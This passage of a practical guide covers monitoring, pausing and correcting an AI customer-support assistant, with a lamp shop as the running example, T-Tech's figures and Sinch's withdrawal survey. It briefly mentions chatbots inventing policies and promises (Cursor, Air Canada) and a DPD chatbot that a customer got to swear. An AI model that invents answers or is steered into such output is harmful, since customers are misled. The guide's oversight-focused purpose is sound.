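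Complaints, reopened tickets, requests for a person and unexpected refunds can reveal errors that the sample misses. The shop should count them by topic, because a rise in one topic can disappear in the total, and compare the counts with the figures from draft mode. A "Not helpful" button, which Freshdesk can put in the assistant's emails, gives another warning and sends the ticket to a person. The shop still needs the sample, because misled customers often don't complain.

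T-Tech's experience with a later assistant, which answers questions about the company's referral programme, shows why one figure isn't enough. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* compares an eight-day trial with about five weeks of monitoring after launch:

| Measure | Trial | After launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversations closed without an operator | 80.8% | 84.4–87.8% |
| Average customer satisfaction | 4.38 | 4.08–4.10 |
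| Reviewed conversations with an error | 9.3% | 12.1% |

A manager who watched only the share of conversations closed without an operator would have seen steady success while the other two measures got worse. T-Tech cautions that the mix of messages and the reviewed samples may have differed between the two periods. Most of the errors may also have been minor, since experts who separately reviewed 722 conversation segments from the trial found critical errors in 0.7%, below T-Tech's limit of 5%. Satisfaction scores are especially uncertain because only 8.8% of the conversations in the trial produced one.

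When staff find an error, they need to know where it began. Wu and colleagues log each step their system takes, so they can tell whether it misread the request, failed to find the right article or chose badly among those it found. The shop should store each message and reply with the score, the model version and the evidence the assistant used, including the wording of the help article at the time. It will also need these records to find other customers who got the same wrong answer.

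### Why a customer who gives up looks satisfied

Suppose a customer's parcel is lost. She asks where it is, and the assistant sends the tracking status, which hasn't changed for nine days. She asks again and gets the same status. She gives up, and after two days of silence the software closes the ticket, which then counts as resolved in the monthly report.

Ordinary settings produce this result. Freshdesk's auto-resolve feature closes a ticket once the customer has been silent for a set number of hours. T-Tech's 45% includes sessions in which the assistant was waiting for a customer who never replied. If a customer wrote again after the timeout, T-Tech counted the message as a new session, so one unsolved problem could appear as two automated sessions.

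A low rate of repeat contact is better evidence that customers got help than a closed ticket is. In the trial of T-Tech's referral assistant, 80.8% of conversations closed without an operator, but the rate of repeat contact within five days was 39.8%. If both figures are shares of the same conversations, between 41% and 60% closed without an operator and without another contact in that time. The scripted bot that the assistant replaced had a slightly higher repeat rate, 42.7%. Some customers may have come back with an unrelated question, and others may have given up, which would make the conversations without repeat contact look more successful than they were.

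The lamp shop can better judge whether the assistant solved a customer's problem by checking what happened next. Software can check the shop's records to see whether a late parcel arrived, or whether the shop paid a refund the assistant had promised. It should also link emails, chats and phone calls from the same customer, because someone who gives up on the assistant may ring instead. When the records can't show whether a problem was solved, staff can write to a random sample of silent customers and ask whether they got what they needed.

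The shop should report automation and quality together, because a manager can improve either one by sacrificing the other. Gupta and colleagues point out that a company can raise satisfaction by sending difficult cases and frustrated customers straight to staff, which lowers the share that the assistant handles. A manager with a target for automation alone is tempted instead to make it harder for customers to reach a person.

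### How often companies withdraw an assistant

The best-known figure comes from Sinch's *The AI Production Paradox* (2026), which reports that 74% of organisations have had to shut down or roll back a customer-facing AI agent. Sinch sells communications infrastructure and blames many of the failures on inadequate communications infrastructure. According to its press release (Sinch, 2026), it surveyed 2,527 senior decision makers at large companies in ten countries in January and February.

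It isn't clear which companies the 74% refers to. The press release applies it to enterprises in general, while Sinch's article applies it to those that had put an agent into use. Of the companies surveyed, 62% had an agent in use at the time. If the 74% covers only them, about 46% of all the companies surveyed had withdrawn one.

Sinch also asked about the main cause of withdrawal. Exposure of customer data was named by 31% of organisations, invented answers were named by 22%, and a lack of records for auditing was named by 16%. The total includes the 24% that reported no withdrawal, so data exposure was the main cause of about 42% of withdrawals. ITPro's *AI agents aren’t cutting it in customer service* describes the invented answers category as hallucinations or brand risks, so it may include replies that were true but embarrassing.

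Among companies that called their safeguards fully mature, a higher share, 81%, had withdrawn an agent. Sinch attributes this to better monitoring, which reveals failures that other companies miss. That is plausible, but some companies may have built their safeguards because an agent had already failed, and companies with more agents have more to withdraw. In the survey, 77% of technical leaders reported a withdrawal, compared with 69% of business leaders, which suggests that some managers don't hear about withdrawals.

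The answers also varied widely by place. Sinch reports withdrawals at 90% of French organisations and 63% of North American ones. Respondents may have understood the question differently, since shutting down and rolling back could mean anything from an afternoon's pause to permanent removal. It is unclear whether Klarna, which kept its AI support after publicly changing course, would count as a withdrawal.

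No independent count of withdrawn assistants seems to exist. ITPro mentions an earlier analysis by the research firm Gartner suggesting that companies were pulling back from AI customer service and rehiring staff, but gives no number. Sinch's survey is reasonable evidence that withdrawals are common among large companies, but not a reliable measure of how common they are.

### When to return a topic to draft mode

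A company should decide in advance what will make it stop sending automatically. For the lamp shop, the list might look like this:

| Trigger | What goes back to draft mode | When automatic sending can resume |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A policy is about to change | Topics that depend on the policy, before the change takes effect | After staff update the articles and new drafts pass a test |
| The vendor installs a new model version | Every topic | After the shop repeats the whole test |
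| Three or more of the 100 parcel replies checked in a week are wrong | Parcel questions | After staff fix the cause and new drafts pass a test |
| One reply exposes another customer's data | Every topic that uses customer records | After staff fix the cause and test the fix on each of those topics |
| The order system is down or out of date | Topics that use order records | When the records are current again |

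Three errors in 100 is a sensitive trigger for stopping automatic sending. If the true error rate is 1%, well within the 2% limit, the shop will still stop about one week in 13 by chance. A false alarm on parcels means reviewing 600 drafts, which takes about 20 hours at two minutes each. But if the error rate rises to 5%, the shop has an 88% chance of noticing in the first week, compared with 56% if it waited for five errors.

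A vendor may change the model without announcing it. To watch for this, the shop can give the assistant the same 50 past messages every morning, in a test copy of its systems, and compare the answers and scores with the previous day's. A sudden shift in many of the answers or scores suggests something has changed, even if nobody has complained.

Software should act on some of these triggers automatically. At T-Tech, it returns a group of issues to draft mode when the group breaches any of its limits, including those on repeat contacts and customer satisfaction. T-Tech then retrains the model and critic on operators' new corrections, sets the threshold again, and puts the pair through another confirmation period before restoring full automation.

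It helps to be able to switch off one part of the assistant without stopping the rest. When Woolworths' assistant Olive talked about its mother, the company removed the scripts responsible and kept Olive running. In January 2024, a customer of the British parcel company DPD got its chatbot to swear and write a poem criticising the company. Mint reports that DPD disabled the chatbot soon afterwards. Stopping everything is right when nobody knows how far a fault extends, but it sends all the assistant's work back to staff at once. In Sinch's survey, 35% of organisations named extra work for support staff as the main consequence of a failed AI agent.

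If the lamp shop returned all 3,000 weekly automatic replies to draft mode, staff would need about 100 hours to review them. If the assistant were unavailable, staff would need 375 hours to write the replies themselves, the full working week of ten people. The shop should decide beforehand who will help, which messages can wait, and what it will tell customers about the delay.

The company should also practise switching off automatic sending. On a quiet morning, someone can switch a topic to draft mode, send a test message on that topic, and confirm that no automatic reply arrives. The test should include a conversation that began before the switch and a reply already waiting in a send delay.

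### Correcting the wrong replies

Switching off automatic sending protects later customers but doesn't help those who have already received a wrong answer. Suppose the shop discovers that for three weeks its assistant has told customers they have 30 days to return clearance goods, when the limit is 14. Even if only four customers have complained, the shop has to find the others who were given the wrong limit, without waiting for them to write.

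Staff can search the records in more than one way. One search might look for returns questions linked to a clearance order, and another for replies that contain the wrong period. If one search finds 120 wrong replies, the other finds 100, and 80 appear in both, the shop has found 140 in all. The overlap gives an estimate of the true total:

$$\frac{120 \times 100}{80} = 150.$$

About ten replies are probably still missing. The estimate assumes that the searches miss different replies, so the real number may be higher if both miss replies with the same unusual wording. Staff should also include replies from draft mode, because a reviewer may have approved the same mistake.

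Customers who can still avoid a loss should get the correction first. Someone whose return is in the post needs it today, but someone who decided to keep the lamp can wait until tomorrow. A person should approve the wording, which can be short: "We wrongly told you that you could return your clearance lamp within 30 days. The limit is 14 days. Because this was our mistake, we will accept the lamp if you post it by the end of this month." An apology for "any confusion" would leave the customer unsure which answer was true.

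Each customer who received the mistake should get the correction through the same channel. Cursor's co-founder corrected the invented login policy on Reddit, which was sensible because the story had spread there. But a customer who had received the email and never read Reddit could have gone on believing the policy was real.

Honouring the wrong answer is often the cheapest option. If 40 of the 150 customers return their goods and the shop loses £12 on each, honouring the answer costs £480. Air Canada refused to honour the wrong answer it gave Moffatt, and the tribunal ordered it to pay interest and fees on top of damages. When a promise is too large to honour, or the customer had good reason to doubt it, as with the 80% discount, the shop should take legal advice and offer to cover what the customer actually lost.

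Errors in the shop's favour need more effort to put right, because the people affected are the least likely to complain. If the assistant had told customers they had 14 days to return a lamp when they had 30, some would have kept lamps they were entitled to return. The shop should reopen the returns period for these customers and tell them. If a reply disclosed someone's address, staff must tell whoever handles data protection the same day, since the law may require the shop to notify the regulator and the person concerned.

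Staff then fix the article, rule or search that caused the error, and add the customers' messages to the test set. Wu and colleagues use logged failures in this way. The failures go into a review queue and a set of cases to replay, and the system doesn't rewrite its own rules or articles while answering customers. People can therefore check each change and reverse it if it makes things worse.
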